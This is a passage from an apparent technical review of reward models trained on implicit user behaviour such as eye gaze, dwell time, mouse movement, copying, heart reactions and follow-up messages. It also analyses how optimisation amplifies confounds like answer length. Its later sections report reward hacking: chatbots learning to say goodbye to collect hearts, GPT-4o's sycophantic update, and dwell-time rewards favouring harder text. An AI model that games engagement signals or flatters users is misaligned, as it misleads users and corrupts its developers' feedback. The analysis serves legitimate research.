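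Caution is also warranted because each person read only one sentence from each pair, so every gaze difference is between two people and partly reflects their reading habits. Averaging over readers should remove much of this noise, but accuracy fell slightly, to 79.8% and 78.2%. Adding predicted gaze for 30 more pairs changed accuracy by less than half a point. A reader stumbling over a grammatical error is also a much simpler case than a reader preferring one competent answer to another.

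Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used only predicted gaze, but went a step further and trained policies with it. They tested a GazeReward-style reward model and also a method that leaves the reward model alone and spreads its score over the answer's tokens. If R is the reward for the whole answer and tᵢ is the predicted total reading time of token i, then

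reward for token i = R × exp(tᵢ) / [exp(t₁) + exp(t₂) + … + exp(tₙ)]

Suppose an answer has a reward of 1 and three tokens with predicted gaze values of 0, 1 and 2. The tokens receive rewards of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the answer's reward is −1, the last token receives the largest share of the penalty. The token rewards always add up to the answer's reward, R, so predicted gaze only changes how that reward is divided among the tokens.

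Both methods reached a stable score in fewer training steps. Another reward model, which had no part in the training, supplied the scores:

| Method | Llama: steps | Llama: final score | Mistral: steps | Mistral: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Reward model with predicted gaze | 28 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| Reward spread by predicted gaze | 22 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 31 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

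The final scores are too close to tell apart, so the benefit is faster training. That speedup may not depend on gaze. Galliamov and colleagues note that an earlier method, which spread the reward according to the reward model's own internal attention, also sped up training. They don't compare their method with that one, or with splitting the reward equally or randomly.

On average, the gaze predictor gave verbs a score of 0.27 and nouns 0.23, while words such as "the" and "to" got 0.04 and 0.01. A rule that gave more credit to nouns and verbs might therefore have much the same effect without a gaze model.

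### Recorded gaze on chatbot answers

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the gaze of people reading the kind of answers that GazeReward had scored. The study used 360 prompts from OASST1, each with two answers of contrasting quality, and divided them into eight sets of 45. Three people worked on each set, 24 in all. Each person judged 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 that they felt unqualified for. They read the two answers one after the other and then picked the better one.

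The answers labelled "chosen" were longer than the rejected ones, with an effect size of d = 3.37. This figure is the mean of 24 readers' average differences in length, divided by the standard deviation of those averages. The averages were bound to be similar, since each covers about 30 pairs and three people saw mostly the same answers. The high d therefore shows that the difference was consistent from reader to reader, but not how large it was in a typical pair or whether nearly every chosen answer was longer.

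Chosen answers also had longer words, which usually take more time to read. Even so, people spent more time per word on the rejected answers. The study ran the same comparison on gaze from the RoBERTa-based predictor. A negative number in the table means that the chosen answers had the lower value, and "unanimous" pairs are those on which all three readers agreed:

| Measure per word | Recorded, all pairs | Predicted, all pairs | Recorded, unanimous | Predicted, unanimous |
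|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

These effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of −0.20 means that the rejected answer had the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs. For predicted gaze, with a d of −0.12, the figure is 55%, so a developer who picked the answer with the lower predicted time per word would do only slightly better than chance.

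Predicted gaze showed weaker differences in total reading time and number of fixations, and none of its differences was statistically significant for the unanimous pairs. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's small training set and its lack of training on this task. For the first fixation, however, the difference was about as large in predicted gaze as in recorded gaze. This makes sense if the first fixation on a word depends mostly on the word itself, which the predictor receives as input, while going back to it depends more on what the reader is thinking.

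The study also compared gaze with the internal attention of language models, which determines how much each token influences the others. Preference training didn't consistently increase the resemblance, though we might expect it to if reward models needed to attend to text as people do. An ordinary Llama 3.1 model generally matched people's gaze better than a reward model built on Llama 3.1. The best matches came from BERT, an older kind of model with no training on preferences.

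### Whose preference the labels record

In these comparisons, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original OASST1 rankings, not to what the 24 readers preferred. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept those labels because developers would use them for training. But the readers' choices matched the labels in only 58% of trials, and one group of three readers matched them in only 42%. Even when all three readers agreed, they matched the labels only 59% of the time.

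This makes it hard to interpret the gaze difference as a sign of liking. Suppose gaze depended only on which answer the reader preferred. The difference would go one way in 58% of trials and the other way in 42%, so the average would show only 16% of it. For that average to be −0.20, the difference between the answers that readers themselves preferred and rejected would have to be about −1.25. That seems far too large, given how much reading times vary, so most of the measured difference probably comes from the texts. Comparing gaze by the readers' own choices would be a more direct test, but the study does not do this.

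### Total time against time per word

The length of the answers alone could produce much of this pattern. Imagine that a reader needs 0.2 seconds for every word, plus 3.5 seconds to look back over any answer and form an opinion of it. Answer A has 70 words and answer B has 45, which are close to the average of 58 in the study:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 70 | 45 |
| Total time | 17.5 s | 12.5 s |
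| Time per word | 0.25 s | 0.28 s |

If a developer takes more looking as a sign of liking, A scores higher on total time and B scores higher on time per word. Neither measure shows which answer the reader preferred, because the reader's times would be the same whichever answer they preferred.

Dividing time by length doesn't remove the effect of length, because the 3.5 seconds add more time per word to a short answer. A developer who noticed this and treated less time per word as the better sign would favour A again. On data like OASST1, where the chosen answers tend to be longer, both this rule and one based on total time would appear to work, but mostly because they measure length.

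The tests in the OASST-ETC study do not adjust for answer length, so part of the recorded difference may come from readers pausing to form an opinion. The predictor doesn't pause in this way, so the difference in predicted gaze must come from the wording of the rejected answers, perhaps because they were clumsier or used less familiar words. Comparing chosen and rejected answers of equal length would show how much of the recorded difference remains.

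## Reward models trained on recorded user behaviour

The OASST-ETC recordings required laboratory eye trackers. To test whether a webcam and a mouse would be enough, Chang and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the data from 59 of them. Each worker picked a topic they wanted to learn about and asked chatbots at least three questions on it. In 695 comparisons, the worker saw two chatbots' answers side by side and marked the better one. This resembles the example of the user who spent 40 seconds on one answer and 15 on the other, except that the researchers also know which answer the person preferred.

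The website logged the mouse position and a gaze estimate about ten times a second. The gaze estimate came from WebGazer, a free program that uses the webcam image to work out where on the screen someone is looking.

The workers may not have behaved like ordinary users. They had to mark a preference before asking the next question, so they did some of their looking to decide which answer they preferred. They also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, which may have kept some of them on answers they had finished with.

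### Predicting the preference

Chang and colleagues trained random forests to predict which answer a worker preferred. A random forest combines the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the mouse spent longer over the left answer. The inputs included the lengths of the question and answers, how long the gaze and the mouse stayed on each answer, and the furthest character they reached. For comparison, the team tested language models given only the text.

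| Information used | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | 53.0% |
| Text | ModernBERT, trained on the preferences | 55.5% |
| All features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features, no mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features, no gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| Selected features, mouse and gaze | Random forest | 64.2% |

The text models did little better than guessing, probably because all the answers came from capable chatbots and the workers knew little about the topics. Behavioural data seems to have helped, even though both answers were usually competent, which makes preferences hard to predict from behaviour.

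The best figure is probably too high. To select features, Chang and colleagues trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 features with the most weight. They then divided the data into five parts for cross-validation, in which a model trains on four parts and predicts the fifth. Some useless features will match the 695 preferences by luck. Because the selection used the test data, it can keep those features, which will then seem to work when the model is tested.

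The forest with all features avoids this problem. Its lead over ModernBERT is about 5 percentage points, or 1.5 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so chance could explain it. Selecting features separately within each training set would show how much of the remaining 3.4 points is real.

Some features may also reveal the choice. The "total" versions of the mouse and gaze features include the time workers spent marking their preference in questions below the answers. If the mouse tended to cross the preferred answer on its way there, these features would work much like the last look in the study of AI-generated images, which predicted the choice mainly because it followed the decision. The "reviewing" versions exclude the estimated marking period, so a forest that used only these would be a cleaner test.

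Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Time features ranked among the most important, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people spending more time on answers they like. Answer lengths had much less weight, but a forest can get information about length from reading time, so the low weight doesn't show that length was unimportant. Their comparison doesn't include a forest that uses only lengths.

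Workers were more likely to prefer the right-hand answer the further they read into it, although the effect flattened out among those who had read very little or a lot. People may stop reading an answer once they have rejected it.

When workers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 5, their behaviour predicted almost nothing about the rating. A random forest explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers rarely changed their rating from one answer to the next within a session, so there was little variation to explain.

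### What the webcam and the mouse measure

Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data did. Webcam estimates of gaze are rough, which may explain why the mouse data helped more even if the mouse is only a rough guide to where people look.

Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, asked 101 people to look at points on their own screens while WebGazer tracked their gaze. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.51 cm. A tracker made by the researchers' own company was off by 2.18 cm in a sample of the same size, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. However, *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar error for WebGazer in a national sample. The median was 3.72 degrees, or about 3.9 cm for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen, compared with 0.76 degrees in the laboratory.

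Two answers side by side on a screen 30 cm wide have at most 15 cm each. An error of 4.5 cm would often assign a look to the wrong line, and could assign a look near the middle of the screen to the wrong answer. The errors in IFLLM may be smaller, because Chang and colleagues used large text and set a minimum accuracy for the tracker. But workers could move on to another topic without recalibrating the tracker, and tracking gets worse as people shift in their seats. Belopolsky and Perdreau found that even their own tracker's error grew by 0.59 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged head movement.

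Mouse position is a poor substitute for eye tracking. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded both as 47 people looked at 2,776 pages of search results. The cursor was on average 373 pixels from where people were looking, on a screen 1,280 pixels wide. An earlier study found an average of 178 pixels, so the distance varies considerably with the task or the page. *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking* (2023) describes earlier work on Wikipedia in which mouse position alone was not accurate enough to show which part of a page someone was reading.

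Scrolling better explains why the mouse features worked. In IFLLM, workers had to move the mouse into an answer's box to scroll through a long answer. Mouse and gaze positions were weakly correlated for short answers but strongly correlated for medium and long ones. When Chang and colleagues trained separate forests for short, medium and long answers, gaze had much more weight for the short ones. The mouse features therefore seem to work largely by showing whether a person kept scrolling.

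This depends on the layout. If both answers had fitted on the screen, or the whole page had scrolled at once, the mouse's position might have been much less informative. Scrolling also brings back the problem of length, because a person who reads both answers to the end has to keep the mouse over the longer one for longer, whichever they prefer.

Workers also moved through the left answer faster than the right one. Their recorded gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right answer and around the top middle of the left one. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people direct their attention.

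The tracker could have produced part of this pattern. The start of a line in the right box and the end of a line in the left box are both near the centre of the screen, so a tracker that pulls its estimates towards the centre would shift the recorded gaze in the direction they observed. Belopolsky and Perdreau suspect that WebGazer smooths its estimates too much, though they didn't test for a pull towards the centre. Since the website placed the chatbots at random, neither explanation would consistently favour one chatbot, but both make viewing times for the left and right boxes hard to compare directly.

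### Training language models on the predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues next used the reward models to label training data. For each pair of answers, they used the prediction of a model that had not trained on that pair to decide which answer counted as chosen. They trained eight small language models, first on all the answers and then with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident labels. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

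| Source of the labels | Average gain in score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 | −9% |
| Text only | 0.12 | −1% |
| Gaze, no mouse | 0.11 | −11% |
| Mouse and gaze | 0.19 | −10% |
| Mouse, no gaze | 0.35 | −11% |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The gain from mouse-only labels is about three standard errors larger than the gain from text-only labels and about two larger than the gain from combined labels. The gains from the other four sources are too close to distinguish.

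Chang and colleagues suggest that the combined forest overfitted the noise in the gaze data. This would fit how they selected features, since a noisy gaze feature that matched the workers' choices by chance would raise the measured accuracy without making the labels more useful.

But accuracy is a poor guide to these gains. A perfect predictor of the workers' preferences would reproduce their stated choices, which produced a gain of only 0.11. Chang and colleagues point out that stated choices come without a level of confidence, so they had to use ordinary DPO for them. The mouse-only forest may have helped by giving less weight to pairs on which the workers were undecided or inconsistent. Weighting the stated choices by the forest's confidence would test this.

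The mouse-only labels improved all eight models and gave a larger gain than the text-only labels for six of them, but the individual results are noisy. GPT-4.1 mini gave the answers OLMo2 1B wrote before DPO average scores ranging from 4.23 to 4.62, depending on which new answers it compared them with. That spread of 0.39 is larger than the best average gain in the table.

Training on behaviour did not make answers longer here, although long answers take more time to read. The forests had learned from stated preferences how viewing time related to preference, which is safer than labelling the answer people looked at longer as the better one.

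A small human evaluation supports part of the result. Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers that one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 30 questions, with two workers rating each answer. DPO on the combined mouse and gaze labels raised the overall human rating by 0.38. Workers found the new answers more relevant but slightly less informative. The evaluation did not test the mouse-only labels, which had performed better.

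For the text-only labels, the paper gives the change in the overall human rating as −0.41 in one table and −0.05 in another. The −0.05 is probably right, because −0.41 is also the result given for a separate question that asked workers to compare the answers directly. Human ratings therefore differed between the two kinds of label, but GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores for the same 30 questions rose by 0.47 with both. The human raters also didn't agree closely with one another, with a correlation of 0.25 for the combined labels.

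Even if the gains are real, a reward model of this kind can't score an answer that nobody has read. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that each new round of training would require showing people new answers and recording their behaviour again.

### Learning from copies

A reward model trained on behaviour doesn't have to take behaviour as an input. ImplicitRM, the method from Wang and colleagues, learns to score the text alone, and uses actions such as copying only as training labels. It assumes that a user copies an answer if and only if they like it and are disposed to act:

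Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if they like it, and T is 1 if they are disposed to act. The log contains only Y. Because Y is 1 only when Y* and T are both 1, a copy means that the user liked the answer and was disposed to act. If there is no copy, the user could have not liked the answer, not been disposed to act, or both.

One network estimates the probability that a user likes an answer, and another estimates the probability that they are disposed to act. Together these give the probability of each explanation. Suppose the networks estimate that 80% of users like an answer and 25% are disposed to act, so that 20% copy it. The table shows what the method infers about a user who didn't copy it, and what it would infer from estimates of 40% and 50%, which also imply that 20% copy it:

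| Group | Copies? | Probability if no copy (80% and 25%) | Probability if no copy (40% and 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, disposed to act | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Likes it, not disposed to act | No | 75% | 25% |
| Dislikes it, disposed to act | No | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| Dislikes it, not disposed to act | No | 18.75% | 37.5% |

The reward model then trains on these probabilities as if they were partial labels. If ŷ is its estimate that the user likes the answer, and w is the probability of liking given the log, then

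loss = −w × log ŷ − (1 − w) × log(1 − ŷ)

For a copied answer, w is 1. For an uncopied answer, w is 0.75 under the first pair of estimates, but a naive method that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would set it to 0. A matching loss trains the estimate of the disposition to act. After each update, the method recalculates the groups and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known ratings. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain:

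| Dataset | Missing copy treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In these tests, Wang and colleagues simulated copies from the ratings rather than recording real ones. They made the tendency to copy depend only on whether the answer was liked, then added or removed copies at random to adjust the share of liked answers that had one. Every liked answer in a dataset therefore had the same chance of being copied, but the method is mainly meant for cases where those chances differ, as they do between factual and conversational answers.

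The simulation also makes the naive method look worse than it might be in practice. If one in ten liked answers is copied, a naive model will predict about a tenth of the true probability of liking for every answer. This lowers R² sharply but keeps the answers in the correct order, and reinforcement learning depends mostly on that order. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers were copied and 0.10 when 90% were.

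Scale can't fully explain ImplicitRM's better results, because it also did better when its rewards were used to train a policy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards responded safely 92.6% of the time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 90.6% with the best competing method's rewards and 83.8% with the naive ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged which responses were safe.

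### Two explanations for the same copies

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss they would get if they knew what every user liked. But they assume that the estimated group probabilities are correct, and the example above shows how much this assumption matters.

If 20% of users copy an answer, then 0.8 × 0.25 and 0.4 × 0.5 explain the log equally well. Training would not necessarily correct the wrong pair. Under the first pair, the average label is

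0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

and under the second it is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

Each average equals the estimate of liking that produced it, so the loss does not move the model from either starting point. More data with the same copy rate would not help. Click models have the same problem when documents never change position.

The two factors are also mathematically interchangeable, and both networks have the same design and receive the same text. If the networks swapped roles, so that 25% of users liked the answer and 80% were disposed to act, the predicted copy rate would still be 20%. The good simulation results show that training can find the right division, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would do so with real users.

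Separating the factors takes outside information or a stronger assumption. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer. If 80% said yes and 20% of all users copied it, the disposition to act would be 25%. The developer could instead assume that the disposition depends only on the question. Then, if 20% of users copied one answer and 10% copied another to the same question, users would be twice as likely to like the first, whatever the disposition was. That assumption is doubtful because a neat list is easier to reuse than a long explanation.

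It is easier to estimate how likely a user is to give feedback from ratings than from copying, because a log records bad ratings as well as good ones. A log of copying doesn't distinguish a user who would have copied a better answer from one who never copies anything. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had ratings for 280 of the 350 replies that a chatbot gave to seven students. They could therefore estimate directly how likely a student was to rate a reply, and their model distinguished rated from unrated replies with an AUC of 0.71.

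### Why the copy model does not fit dwell time

ImplicitRM treats every positive signal as proof that the user liked the response. This is roughly true of copying but not of dwell time. Even for copying, Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception, and a user might also copy a wrong answer to complain about it.

Suppose a developer counts a reading of 30 seconds or more as the positive signal, and two answers of equal length produce these results:

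| | Clear answer | Confusing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 80% | 40% |
| Long readings among those who like it | 50% | 60% |
| Long readings among those who dislike it | 10% | 70% |
| Long readings among all users | 42% | 66% |

The method would set w to 1 for every long reading, so its estimate for the confusing answer would be at least 66%, although only 40% of users like it. The method can allow for satisfied users who don't produce the signal, but the estimate is too high because dissatisfied users produce it too, and do so more often when the text is confusing.

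A model for dwell time would need a separate probability that someone who dislikes an answer still spends a long time reading it. This is similar to the probability of a mistaken click in the affine correction for trust bias. A search engine can estimate the probability of a mistaken click for each position and apply it to many documents. But the probability of long reading would change with the wording of each answer, so a developer would need stated preferences to estimate it.

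The deployed systems described earlier mostly learn from deliberate actions. Meta used the hearts that people give to chatbot messages, and Cursor uses programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. These signals have their own biases, but unlike long dwell times, they can't result merely from a person struggling with a difficult paragraph.

### The course of a conversation

Timing and repetition across a conversation can also serve as a signal. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant that users had rated for satisfaction. They converted each message into a single embedding and measured the distances between embeddings, which show, for example, whether the assistant keeps repeating itself or the user abruptly changes the subject. They added the number of turns and the pauses between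 them, and trained a random forest to predict satisfaction from these features.

Given two conversations with different ratings, the forest picked the more satisfying one 68.2% of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70.0% of the time, and a combination of the two reached 80.2%. Gooding and Grefenstette always tested on a user whose conversations were left out of training, so these results don't depend on recognising a person's habits.

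The forest and the language model nearly tied, but the comparison favoured the forest, which had trained on satisfaction ratings while the language model had only received instructions. A text model trained on the same ratings would be a fairer comparison. Several features also use the goal that participants wrote down for each conversation, which ordinary users don't supply. The method discards the words, but the distances between messages still depend on their meaning.

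More interaction usually went with less satisfaction. Each additional turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower on the five-point scale, though the number of turns had no significant effect in creative tasks. Repetitive replies were an especially strong sign of low satisfaction, and satisfaction was highest at intermediate pause lengths. A reward for keeping people talking would therefore have favoured less satisfying interactions in most of these conversations. Gooding and Grefenstette tested only predictions and did not train a language model on the reward.

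Liu and colleagues found that users' follow-up messages are difficult to use, although they should be easier to interpret than dwell time or gaze because people often say what is wrong. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. A model that learns to repeat praised answers could learn to comply with such requests.

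They therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with the user's complaint or from the original question alone, and trained smaller models on the results. Using WildChat conversations, including the complaint raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9. It lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, from 28.0 to 23.4.

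Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback that explained the correction, and 86.3% without feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. When the large model had fixed an error only with feedback, they asked a strong language model which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

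In real conversations, feedback raised the share of complaints that the large model resolved from 70% to 89%. The judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of the cases where feedback had made the difference. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from planted errors, because the language model that decided which complaints had been resolved agreed only slightly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

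Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback, so they haven't shown that it would improve one. But their result weakens any test that uses a language model as the judge, including the WildBench scores and most of the IFLLM results. Such a judge may miss the improvements that only users could have pointed out, which are the main reason to collect their feedback.

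## How a confounded signal changes the reward model and the policy

If a developer labels whichever of two answers the user looked at longer as "chosen", what the reward model learns depends on why the user looked longer.

### An equation for dwell time

Suppose the logarithm of the time someone spends on an answer is a sum:

log time = user + prompt + γ × quality + λ × log length + δ × difficulty + position + noise

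The user term captures how slowly the person reads, and the prompt term captures how much time the question takes. γ, λ and δ set how strongly quality, length and difficulty affect the time. Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects multiply. For illustration, if γ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, one more point of quality adds 35% to the time, and doubling the length multiplies it by 1.74. Doubling the length less than doubles the time because people skip parts of long answers.

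When one user sees two answers, A and B, to one prompt, the user and prompt terms are the same for both and cancel:

log(time on A / time on B) = γ × quality gap + λ × log(length of A / length of B) + δ × difficulty gap + position gap + noise

Random left-right placement turns the position gap into extra noise, but the length and difficulty gaps remain.

Now suppose A is the better answer, with a quality of 1 and 150 words, while B has a quality of 0 and 400 words. They are equally difficult. Leaving position aside, the expected difference is

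0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × log(150/400) = 0.3 − 0.785 = −0.485

If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, A gets the longer look with probability σ(−0.485), or 38%, so the worse answer wins about 62% of the comparisons. If the worse answer were 218 words long, 45% longer than the better one, it would win half.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, so with enough of these labels a reward model would learn

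r = 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × log length + δ × difficulty

More data would bring the model closer to this reward, but not to quality. A more precise eye tracker wouldn't help either, since halving the noise would raise the worse answer's share of wins from 62% to 73%. Random placement does little for this pair, because a position gap of 1 in either direction would lower that share only from 62% to 59%.

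The user who spent 40 seconds on 160 words and 15 seconds on 60 words fits this equation well. The natural logarithm of 40/15 is 0.98, and length accounts for 0.785 of it. That leaves about 0.2 for quality, difficulty, position and noise together, and the noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.8.

The user term cancels only because the equation adds the same amount to both answers. If some people read long answers to the end and others give up after a paragraph, λ differs from person to person, and comparing two answers read by the same person doesn't remove that difference.

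### What optimisation adds

When training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy has a simple form:

probability under the policy ∝ probability under the starting model × exp(r/β)

With the reward above, exp(r/β) contains the factor length^(0.8/β). At a β of 0.1, that is length to the eighth power. The table assumes that the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and shows how often the trained policy would write B, out of the times it writes either:

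| β | How many times likelier B is than A | Share of B, the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 127 | 99% |

Users looked longer at the worse answer in 62 of 100 comparisons, which is slightly more often than chance. If a reward model learns this preference from looking time, a policy trained on it with a weak KL penalty will give the worse answer almost every time.

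Optimisation amplifies real quality in the same way. If both answers had 150 words, the better one's share would rise from 50% to 95% at a β of 0.1. The damage therefore depends on which answers the model can write. Training increases both length and quality when longer answers are also better. When the two conflict, an answer that is one point worse in quality still earns a higher reward if it is more than 45% longer, whatever β is.

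A policy also writes text that no user has seen. If the logged answers ran from 50 to 400 words, a reward model that learned to score longer answers higher might still do so at 2,000 words, even though users would have stopped reading by then. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it treats a move towards length the same way as a move towards quality.

### Text written to hold the eyes

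No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on gaze or dwell time alone and measured how its answers changed in length, difficulty and quality. Of the studies already described, Kiegeland et al. report no such measurements in their abstract, while Galliamov and colleagues and Bondar and colleagues used gaze only to supplement other labels or rewards. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest gaze-based reward model, which treats attention as spreading out around the point of gaze and fading with distance. Its main result is better accuracy at predicting preferences, which tests the reward model rather than a policy.

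*High Quality Related Search Query Suggestions using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an older system that put dwell time into the reward of a text generator. A generated search suggestion earns a reward of 1 if the user later views results for at least five seconds or takes another positive action, such as applying for a job. Viewing for longer than five seconds earns no extra reward, so training put little pressure on the generator to increase viewing time beyond that.

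The closest test comes from Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*. They trained no policy. Instead, as Llama 3.2 wrote short stories, a second model predicted how long readers would spend on each word before their eyes first left it. At each step, the program ranked the eight leading continuations by

score = log probability + weight × predicted reading time

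The logarithm of the optimal policy in the previous section is the same expression, with a weight of 1/β. A weight of 2 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.5, with predicted reading time as the entire reward, but only roughly, because the program searches for high-scoring text instead of sampling from that policy. The predicted times are relative to an average, so a typical word adds almost nothing to the score. The score therefore doesn't reward length itself, and the experiment in effect tests only the difficulty term.

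Positive weights produced fewer words, but longer and rarer ones. Weights above 3 or below -3 sometimes produced highly repetitive text. At a weight of 5, one story began "Emma's perpetual existence revolved around mediocrity" and soon included a very long hyphenated word.

Twenty-four people, half of them native English speakers, each read two stories at weights of −2, 0 and 2. At a weight of 2, they spent significantly longer on each word and found the stories more difficult, especially if English was not their first language. Their interest ratings barely changed. For native speakers, the length and familiarity of the words explained all of the increase in reading time.

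So people looked at the text for longer without finding it more interesting, though with six stories per weight and a four-point scale, the study could have missed a small change in interest. Säuberli and colleagues wanted to control reading ease, for instance for language learners, and a negative weight did make the stories easier. But they found it harder to shorten reading times than to lengthen them, because the effort of reading has a lower limit and no upper one. A policy rewarded for reading time could therefore keep increasing it by making the text harder to read.

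### Length bias in reward models

Beyond this experiment, the evidence comes from other signals and applies only by analogy. The best-measured of these is answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that answers tend to get longer during RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

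| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favoured the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Longer answers accounted for 98% of the policy's improvement in reward. On Stack, the starting answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

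Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. Their confident predictions tended to follow length, including most of the wrong ones. The dwell-time equation assumes that a reward model recovers each influence at its true strength, but these results suggest that the model may exaggerate length, which is easy to learn from text, and neglect quality, which is hard to learn. With dwell time as the label, length would affect the label directly as well as being easier to learn than quality.

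Removing the length imbalance from the data had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, by similar margins. On WebGPT, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The method succeeded on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and a simulated judge preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

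### Hearts, thumbs and replies

Meta dealt with the length confound when it trained a chatbot on heart reactions. Han and colleagues checked that their reward model had little correlation with length, and the policy's answers changed in length by no more than 2%. They trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

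| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so turn after turn, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

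This happened even though the reward model had passed a demanding test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had optimised those versions for hearts, so they had not exploited the link between hearts and goodbyes. A reward model trained on dwell time could pass the same kind of test and fail in the same way. Even if the developer removed the effect of length from its scores, the effect of difficulty would remain.

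Testing the finished policy may not reveal the problem either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

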